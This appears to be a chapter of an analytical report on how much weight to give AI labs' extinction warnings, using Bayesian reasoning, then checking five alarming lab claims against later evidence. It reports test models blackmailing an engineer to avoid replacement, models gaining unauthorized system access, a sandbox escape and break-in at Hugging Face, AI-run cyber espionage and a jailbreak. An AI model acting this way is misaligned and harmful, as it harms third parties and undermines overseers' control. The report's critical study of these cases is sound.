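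## What warnings cost the companies, and how much weight they deserve

A company that says its technology could kill everyone gives officials a reason to restrict it, gives plaintiffs a statement to quote in court, and makes its product harder to like. People who make the hype argument count the money and influence that a warning might bring in, but usually leave out these harms. The more a warning harms a lab, the less likely the lab is to issue one it does not believe. A costly signal is a statement or act whose harms to the sender would deter anyone who did not believe what it conveys.

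### Trouble with the government

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not filter users by nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the US government used export controls this way. After Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, according to a company post reproduced in Willison (2026).

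Most of the evidence suggests that something other than a warning caused this order, so it is a poor example of a warning backfiring. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials thought someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, cites media reports that researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, found the method and took it to the White House. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the way Anthropic responded to concerns about the model.

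None of these accounts mentions extinction. Amodei had cited Mythos as an example of the danger two days earlier, which may have made officials more willing to believe the worst, but nobody has shown that it did. David Linthicum, a technology analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thought investors should have expected the government to step in once companies built something powerful enough to scare people. On that view, the order resulted from building the model, and Anthropic might have faced it even if it had never mentioned extinction.

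Anthropic's S-1, the form an American company files before first selling shares to the public, more directly links the company's public statements to harm it might suffer. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company wrote that its positions and "statements by our executives" had attracted criticism from influential politicians. The company listed possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It also said that it expected to keep speaking out.

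Even in Washington, though, extinction warnings are only one of several grievances. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The dispute is still in court. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, ruled out Anthropic's return as a supplier, according to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. The Pentagon penalized Anthropic for limiting how customers use its product, which is different from warning about it.

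### Lawsuits and proposed bans

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, citing cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that AI could someday destroy humanity (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

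Warnings help plaintiffs because a company that has publicly described a danger cannot easily argue later that it was unforeseeable, so corporate lawyers usually want executives to say little about how a product might hurt people. But Meta is also a defendant in the nonprofits' lawsuit, even though Zuckerberg has dismissed fears of an AI takeover as hysterical. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) gives bioweapons and cyberattacks as the grievance in its full headline. The executives' warnings probably made the complaint more quotable, but the nonprofits could have sued without them.

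In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law, and Reason magazine argued in November that the bill's wording would criminalize some of today's AI. If a warning raised the chance of such a ban by one percentage point, and the ban would halve Anthropic's value of roughly $1.5 trillion, the expected cost to shareholders would be about $7.5 billion.

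Listeners can respond this way without trusting the speaker. After Coxon's resignation, the British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a letter in which he wrote that some people feared the end of humanity and others saw "marketing hype", and that governments had to act either way. A lab that warned of extinction purely as advertising would therefore risk regulation even from people who recognized the warnings as advertising.

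### Image, investors and staff

In Fast Company Middle East's *AI’s got a brand problem. The CEOs aren’t helping*, columnist Rob Walker says he thinks the AI companies have let fear define their brands. He asks readers to imagine Steve Jobs introducing the iPhone by dwelling on what it might do to attention spans and democracy. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* similarly complains that founders who told people AI could replace them or worse now seem baffled that people believed it.

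The public has become warier of AI. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center poll in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. But 71% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so extinction warnings may explain very little of the change. Walker notes that people are using AI more even as their opinion of it worsens. So far the industry seems to have lost political goodwill rather than sales.

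Investors were mostly unconcerned by the September warnings. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) quotes an S&P analyst who answered "No" when asked whether he cared about the AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. But the investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared that doom talk would lead the White House to take a stake in the companies and dilute other shareholders. If most investors agree with Singh, a warning costs a lab very little in the stock market, and it is a mistake to treat it as a sacrifice.

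Staff who resign over safety take their expertise with them, and some become well-informed public critics. When one person leaves a lab with thousands of employees, the embarrassment hurts the lab much more than the lost skill.

### Reasons to stay silent

Most large companies do not mention awkward risks. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Among the top 100, 32% acknowledged none. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% misalignment.

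The sample Saeri and colleagues drew excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no listed shares at the time. The figures still show that a technology company can say nothing about losing control of AI without standing out. Some of the silent companies may think the danger is imaginary, and readers cannot tell from a public document whether a company is silent out of disbelief or caution.

Labs have discouraged criticism in some documented cases. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity this way. The company then released former employees from the agreements. That summer Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had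 contained non-disparagement clauses, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but that much of what worried them was legal. California's SB 53 later gave some protection to lab employees who report catastrophic risks.

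Companies can also withhold research. Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, and that an economist had quit over it; OpenAI disputed this account. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's 2026 assessment. A company may have good commercial reasons for such secrecy, but outsiders still cannot see what it withheld.

These cases suggest that a lab has different incentives for different kinds of bad news. A warning that AI in general could end the world implies that the whole industry is important, and may make the lab that issues it look responsible. An admission that the lab's own safety team is too small, or that its latest model deceived its testers, damages that lab in particular. OpenAI's chief executive spoke freely about extinction in the same years that the company's exit agreements discouraged former staff from criticizing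 it. Specific, embarrassing admissions therefore deserve more weight than general alarm.

### Likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here, "the danger is real" means that AI will kill everyone or permanently take control unless people change course. A person who gives this claim a 5% chance has prior odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

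Suppose a lab would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings also bring publicity. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying the listener's prior odds of 1/19 by 1.5 gives odds of about 0.079, so the warning should raise this listener's estimate only slightly, from 5% to about 7%.

Now suppose someone does something much harder to explain by self-interest. It would happen 50% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not. The ratio is 10, so the same listener should raise their estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 5% to about 35%. All of these numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones.

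| What the listener observes | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab that warns readily issues a warning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| The same lab stays silent | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 1.3% |
| A lab that would warn just as often either way issues a warning | 90% | 90% | 1 | 5.0% |
| A company that usually keeps quiet issues a warning | 5% | 2% | 2.5 | 11.6% |
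| A person does something very costly | 50% | 5% | 10 | 34.5% |

If a lab would warn just as often whether or not the danger is real, its warning is useless as evidence and the listener should stay at 5%. A warning should lower that estimate only if the lab is more likely to issue it when the danger is not real. A motive to warn regardless does not have that effect, so skeptics are mistaken when they treat an obviously self-serving warning as a sign that there is nothing to worry about, as they often do.

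Incentives to stay silent affect the calculation too. A warning from a company that rarely discusses danger is stronger evidence than a warning from one that often does, even if both are sincere. The quiet company's silence is almost no evidence either way, because with the table's numbers it would be silent 95% of the time if the danger were real and 98% of the time if it were not. But if Anthropic suddenly stopped warning about extinction without being pressured to, that would be mildly reassuring.

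A lab that has warned once will almost certainly warn again, whatever the truth, so its later warnings have likelihood ratios close to 1 and add little evidence. Someone who mistook ten warnings from one lab for independent evidence, and multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each, would go from a probability of 5% to 75%. Warnings from colleagues aren't independent either. Hubinger and Marks work at the same company, see much of the same evidence and talk to the same people, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers. Researchers also move between labs, so even warnings from different companies are not fully independent.

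### From sincerity to truth

A sacrifice can show that someone believes in a danger, but the belief can still be wrong. Suppose a lab employee has an 80% chance of believing in the danger if it is real and a 40% chance if it is not, since people who already hold such beliefs are more likely to work there. Suppose also that one in five believers would resign in protest, and that nobody else would. The chance of such a resignation is then 16% if the danger is real and 8% if it is not. Because the resignation is twice as likely if the danger is real, it would raise a 5% estimate of the danger's probability to only about 9.5%, even though it proves that the employee is sincere.

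In this example, no sacrifice, however large, could raise the ratio above 2, because the limit depends on how well the person's beliefs follow the facts. A ratio of 10 requires someone who probably would not be worried if the danger were imaginary. A skeptic who took a job at a lab, saw unpublished test results and resigned in alarm might qualify, but someone who had feared extinction since college and joined the lab for that reason probably would not. Critics who say that lab employees live in a bubble are in effect claiming that the ratio is low, which does not require accusing anyone of lying.

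### Interviews and securities filings

Interviews are the weakest of the common kinds of evidence. They take little of an executive's time and attract attention, and The State of AI, a news site, argues that talk of existential risk has long required little sacrifice from Anthropic because it sets the company apart from its rivals. An interview is stronger evidence when the speaker admits something that makes their employer look bad. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic was not clearly on track to find a way to align a superintelligence is harder to explain as advertising than his estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

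The State of AI considers securities filings much better evidence, because executives face legal liability for them. Anthropic's S-1 of October 26, 2026 states that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan counts about 94 pages of risk factors in the roughly 300-page filing. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) notes that few companies, if any, have told investors that their technology might cause human extinction.

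But under US securities law, investors can rarely sue because a company overstated a risk. They can sue over false statements in a registration statement and over important facts the company left out. A cautious lawyer would therefore mention extinction even if Anthropic's directors thought it extremely unlikely, especially since the chief executive had publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25% and an omission would have looked strange. The general warning in the S-1 largely repeats the interviews, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

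Most of the risk section concerns ordinary matters such as debt and competition, so its length is also misleading. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. That is some evidence against the view that Anthropic thinks fear attracts investors, because the S-1 would have been the obvious place to emphasize extinction if it believed that.

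The filing's factual claims deserve more trust than its fears, because investors could sue if Anthropic had misstated the facts. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four of the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Nolan also quotes the company's admission that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their objectives. These disclosures are good evidence that labs have trouble containing and inspecting their models, but that is only one step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

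### Resignations and pauses

Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic equity when he resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, took a bigger risk. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement even though he believed he would lose vested equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later changed its policy and let him keep the equity. But because he expected to lose it, his refusal is very hard to explain unless he believed what he was saying.

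Resignations are still limited as evidence, most obviously because they contain little information about the danger itself. A columnist in Fortune (2026) took Coxon's warning seriously but wanted "receipts", meaning documents or test results that other people could check. Even one such document or result could be stronger evidence than any sacrifice, because it would let outsiders judge the danger for themselves.

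The less obvious weakness of resignations as evidence is that the labs are large. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, and each would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of quitting with a public warning in a given year even if the danger were imaginary. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%, so the news that somebody resigned is nearly worthless as evidence. The share of informed employees who resign is more informative, and so is whether that share rises after they see something new. The thousands who stay are evidence against the danger, although many of them are worried and think they can do more good inside.

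OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are unusual because a company, rather than an individual, gave something up. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

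Eleven days is about 3% of a year, a noticeable loss for a company in a close race, though OpenAI could presumably use some of the idle chips to serve customers. A lab that cared only about appearances could have issued another statement instead. But a company that did not believe the extinction warnings might also have paused, because a model that gets onto the internet without permission could break into someone's computers and get its maker sued. OpenAI agents had already attacked another AI company in July. The pauses are therefore strong evidence that OpenAI worries about controlling its current models, but weaker evidence that it expects a future model to kill huge numbers of people.

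### Why they keep building

The simplest objection to the warnings is that people who believed them would stop building AI. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released its statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and the psychologist Steven Pinker. People can evidently accuse Anthropic of inconsistency whether they have spent years warning about extinction, like Tegmark, or ridiculing the idea, like Pinker.

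The organizers pointed out that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause even if other developers did not. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces how this happened. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 implied that the company would stop training if its safety measures fell behind, and one critic said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". But Anthropic reserved the right from the beginning to change the commitments if other developers did not match them. In October 2024 the company replaced some numerical limits with more qualitative ones, and the rating group SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The essay correctly notes that each step came at a higher valuation, but Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that almost any decision would fit that pattern.

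The labs answer that others would build the technology anyway. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls humanity's passage through this period "turbulent and inevitable", and argues that if one company held back, others would do the work nearly as fast. Anthropic describes its existence as a bet that it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than careless ones.

This answer is consistent with believing the warnings. Suppose an executive thinks the risk of catastrophe is 12% if only less careful companies build superintelligence, and 10% if the executive's own lab is among the leaders. The executive can warn about a 10% risk and still keep the lab running. But a well-funded lab may also make its competitors hurry. If that raises the risk to 13%, the executive ought to close the lab and campaign against the rest. Nobody can measure these effects, and the executives who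 have to estimate them become very rich if they conclude that their presence helps.

Anthropic cannot easily blame its shareholders either. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance investors' profits against its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, and a trust without a financial stake can choose most of the board. If the company keeps racing, the reason is competition or its leaders' own judgment. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

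History suggests that sincere people often reason this way. Many physicists on the Manhattan Project were horrified by the atomic bomb but built it because they feared that Germany would build one first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but nearly everyone else stayed.

A lab's decision to keep building is weaker evidence of insincerity than critics suppose. Suppose someone initially sees a 50% chance that a lab's leaders believe their warnings. If all insincere leaders would keep building and 80% of sincere ones would too, learning that the lab kept building lowers that probability only to 44%. If only 20% of sincere leaders would keep building, it falls to 17%.

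## Alarming lab results and what later checks showed

Forecasts of extinction are hard to check, but the labs also make alarming claims about particular models, for example that one resorted to blackmail in a test or that one is too good at hacking to release. Outsiders can often find out within months whether these claims were right. Five made since 2019 have become stock examples, both for people who think the danger is growing and for people who think the labs exaggerate. None of the five was an extinction warning, so a lab could be right about all of them and still be wrong about extinction.

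### From a test to a headline

A lab runs many tests on a new model and describes some of them in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and dangers published with the model. System cards for leading models often exceed a hundred pages. The lab's press staff choose a few findings for a blog post, and reporters choose one of those for a headline. At each step, people tend to keep the most striking results and shorten the account of how the lab got them.

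Reporting only the most alarming result can exaggerate the danger even if every published number is accurate. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in each of 20 scenarios, and the lab runs each scenario 20 times. There is about a 94% chance that the model will misbehave in at least 20% of the runs of at least one scenario. Readers who hear only about that scenario will think the model misbehaves at least twice as often as it does. Labs also adjust scenarios until a model misbehaves, which is a sensible way to look for weaknesses but a poor way to estimate how often they will cause trouble.

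Caveats sometimes get lost in press coverage of test results. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could finish a simulated attack that had defeated every earlier model. The institute added that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Computing emphasized the model's success in an article titled *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, although the word "unprecedented" does not appear in the institute's post. Quinn, writing for the site Digit, emphasized the caveat and told readers that the jury was still out.

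Skeptical reporters also leave out caveats. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, a critical article about an Anthropic announcement, states that the hackers used Claude to breach at least 30 organizations. Anthropic had said the hackers targeted roughly thirty and succeeded in a small number of cases.

Selection can also hide bad news, because labs write system cards for models they are about to release, and a model that only staff use may never get one. The model most responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was such an internal prototype, and the public learned what it could do only because it attacked another company. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former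 OpenAI board member, who wants more visibility into "how AI companies are using their own AI internally".

The published results are therefore probably more dramatic than those of a typical test, and the public record of what happens inside the labs is incomplete. Neither point shows whether a particular announcement was right. To judge that, it helps to ask what the lab claimed, what it stood to gain, who outside the lab could check the claim, and what later evidence showed.

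### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in plausible English. The company released a small version but held back the largest because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Journalists simplified this in headlines about an AI too dangerous to release.

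The best-known sample of GPT-2's writing was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI disclosed in the caption that the story had taken ten tries, but readers could easily miss this.

The publicity over GPT-2 came at a useful time for OpenAI, which set up a for-profit arm the next month and announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. There is no evidence that the publicity led to the investment. Withholding the model also annoyed many researchers, who could not check OpenAI's results without it.

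In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released their own copy of the full-sized model that OpenAI had withheld. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The delay may have given people time to prepare, which would make a correct warning look mistaken afterwards. But no wave of misuse followed even in the months after November, when anyone could download the model, so OpenAI seems to have overestimated this model's danger. Its broader worry was sounder, since by 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found more than a thousand sites full of AI-generated articles, most of them created after much better models became available.

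Skeptics often cite GPT-2 as proof that AI labs raise false alarms. The case shows that a lab can be wrong when it calls a model too dangerous to release, and that others may copy a withheld model after only six months. It is weak evidence about newer models, which can do many things that GPT-2 could not.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails showing that the company was about to replace it with another AI system and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In 84% of runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, even when the emails said that the new system shared its values.

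A month later, Anthropic reported testing 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

Publishing these results brought Anthropic attention and perhaps a reputation for candor. It also showed customers that the company's best model had tied for the worst score, which was unlikely to help sell it as an office assistant. Anthropic said it knew of no such behavior in real use and had deliberately left the models few ways to avoid replacement other than blackmail. A news story that omitted these points would suggest that Claude was likely to blackmail its users, which Anthropic never claimed.

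That July, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticized the wider field these tests belong to. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, to 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. They say the ape researchers credited the animals with too many human traits, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for.

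The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky is a famous example from that period. He learned more than a hundred signs, and Herbert Terrace, the psychologist who ran the project, at first believed that Nim was forming sentences. After studying the videotapes, Terrace concluded that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers to get rewards.

A skeptic can explain the blackmail in a similar way. Language models have learned from many stories in which a threatened machine fights back, and an inbox that contains an affair, a deadline and little else resembles the start of such a story. The model may just be continuing it. If so, the test is poor evidence that Claude has a desire to survive. The behavior would still matter, because an assistant with access to someone's real email might continue the same story there.

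The complaint about anecdotes applies more to the news coverage than to Anthropic's study, which ran each scenario many times and compared different conditions. In one comparison, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. The model used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, but in less than 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This could mean that models would behave worse in real situations than in tests, but that is uncertain because what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what determines its actions.

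Anthropic also published its code, so anyone could repeat the experiment. Later in 2025 the researcher Francesca Gomez tried the scenario on ten models and found blackmail in about 39% of runs on average. When she gave the models a way to report their concerns to an outside party that guaranteed a pause and a review, the rate fell to about 1%. Her work confirms that the behavior is real and supports the suspicion that it depends heavily on the models' lack of alternatives.

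Nobody has measured how often a model would do this in an ordinary office, where it would usually have plenty of alternatives. The 96% figure is accurate for the situation Anthropic invented, but it should not be used as an estimate for any other.

### The espionage report

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The report puts the AI's share of the work at 80–90% and describes the campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

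Spies' misuse of Claude was embarrassing for Anthropic, but the company also drew a commercial lesson from it, arguing that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers made it "crucial for cyber defense".

Security experts complained mainly about the evidence. When security companies report an attack, they usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and files the attackers used, so that other organizations can search their own systems for them. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with organizations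 that have information-sharing agreements with it. Some outsiders could therefore check the claims, but the public does not know what they found.

Klein's own account also makes the campaign sound less autonomous than the announcement did. He said that people built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part, and reviewed Claude's results before it moved to the next stage. He estimated that the job would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Claude therefore saved a lot of labor, but the attack was far from fully autonomous.

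The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted. Suppose an AI carries out 1,000 routine steps of an attack and a person makes five decisions. The AI has done 99.5% of the steps if each decision counts as one, but the attack may depend on those five decisions. Anthropic mentions four to six critical decision points in each campaign. Jen Easterly, who used to run the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave the company credit for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated or how often people had to step in.

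The next day, Anthropic corrected its claim that the AI made "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". If the actual rate was about three per second, anyone who repeated the original figure overstated it by a factor of several hundred.

Claude also made mistakes, including inventing credentials and presenting public information as secret. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* suggests that such errors may explain why so few attacks succeeded. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, would have expected Chinese spies to use a private model rather than an American one whose owner could watch them, and she wondered whether they wanted someone to notice.

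Three months later, findings from Google gave the skeptics some support. CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle* reported that the company had found state groups using its Gemini models for research, troubleshooting and writing malicious code, but had found none that automated large parts of an attack. Google analyst John Hultquist thought spies might not want the extra speed if it made them easier to detect. The findings suggested that such automation was still rare, but they could not show that Anthropic had misdescribed its own case, because they covered the use of Google's models.

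By September 2026, automated attacks had become more common. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who used a group of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours, without an operator handling the troubleshooting. Anthropic said the same month that the method it described in 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

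Anthropic made that second statement in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which is easier to check than the earlier report because it includes indicators of compromise and notes that Microsoft had published its own account of one of the techniques in July. Anthropic also warns that its cases are the "most notable and novel" and are not typical.

Anthropic was therefore right, and early, in saying that AI could take over much of the work of a cyberattack. Going by Klein's description, it overstated how little humans were involved. The 80–90% figure and the attribution to China have not been publicly confirmed.

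### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Mythos Preview only to selected organizations made the company look both powerful and responsible. It also meant giving up sales to everyone else, at least for a while.

Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Altman called the announcement "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to someone telling you that they have built a bomb, are about to drop it on you, and "will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, and his comparison does not deny that the danger is real. Whether Mythos was as capable as Anthropic said is a separate question, and it was soon tested.

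The UK institute had access to the model and published its findings that month. In the simpler of its two kinds of test, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder kind simulates an attack on a whole company network. One of these simulations, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

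The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* lists several reasons for caution. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation that represents an industrial system. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

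In May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since no model had finished it before.

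Altman's company, OpenAI, evidently soon built something similar to Mythos. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. In February it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster estimate. By July OpenAI was encouraging defenders to apply for "trusted access" to its models' hacking abilities, an arrangement much like the one Altman had mocked.

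Anthropic's claim about a large jump in ability held up, but some retellings of it did not. After the Associated Press reported in June that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified US government systems, people began asking whether it had hacked the National Security Agency. It had not, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. No test can show whether Anthropic restricted the model out of caution, for publicity, or both. It is also unclear how many attacks the restriction prevented, since that depends on what hackers would have done with the model.

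### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that there was no evidence of tampering with public models. The company had used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose system had attacked it.

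Five days later OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to test the models' hacking ability, and during the test they escaped from an isolated environment. OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and promoted its trusted-access program in the same post.

Many security experts disliked the announcement's tone. Marcus Hutchins, a hacker and security researcher, told Straight Arrow that it was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", and that the real story was OpenAI's recklessness. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, wrote that both companies came out looking too good. The media researcher Johannes Klingebiel thought describing an AI as "going rogue" shifted the blame from the company to the model. He added that reporters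 on a deadline tend to repeat the wording of a press release.

Some people went further and called the attack itself a marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, calls that ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for several days. The dates support Platformer, since the intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face had reported it publicly and to law enforcement before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19. To stage this, OpenAI would have had to attack another company and then wait for the victim to announce it. Hutchins's milder charge, that OpenAI described a failure in flattering terms, is much easier to believe.

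Outsiders wanted more information than a blog post provided. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another AI company, asked for a detailed transcript. Forlini reported that OpenAI had not explained how its models worked together or whether its internal controls had failed. At the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed. Fortune (2026) described the incident as the first significant autonomous AI hack.

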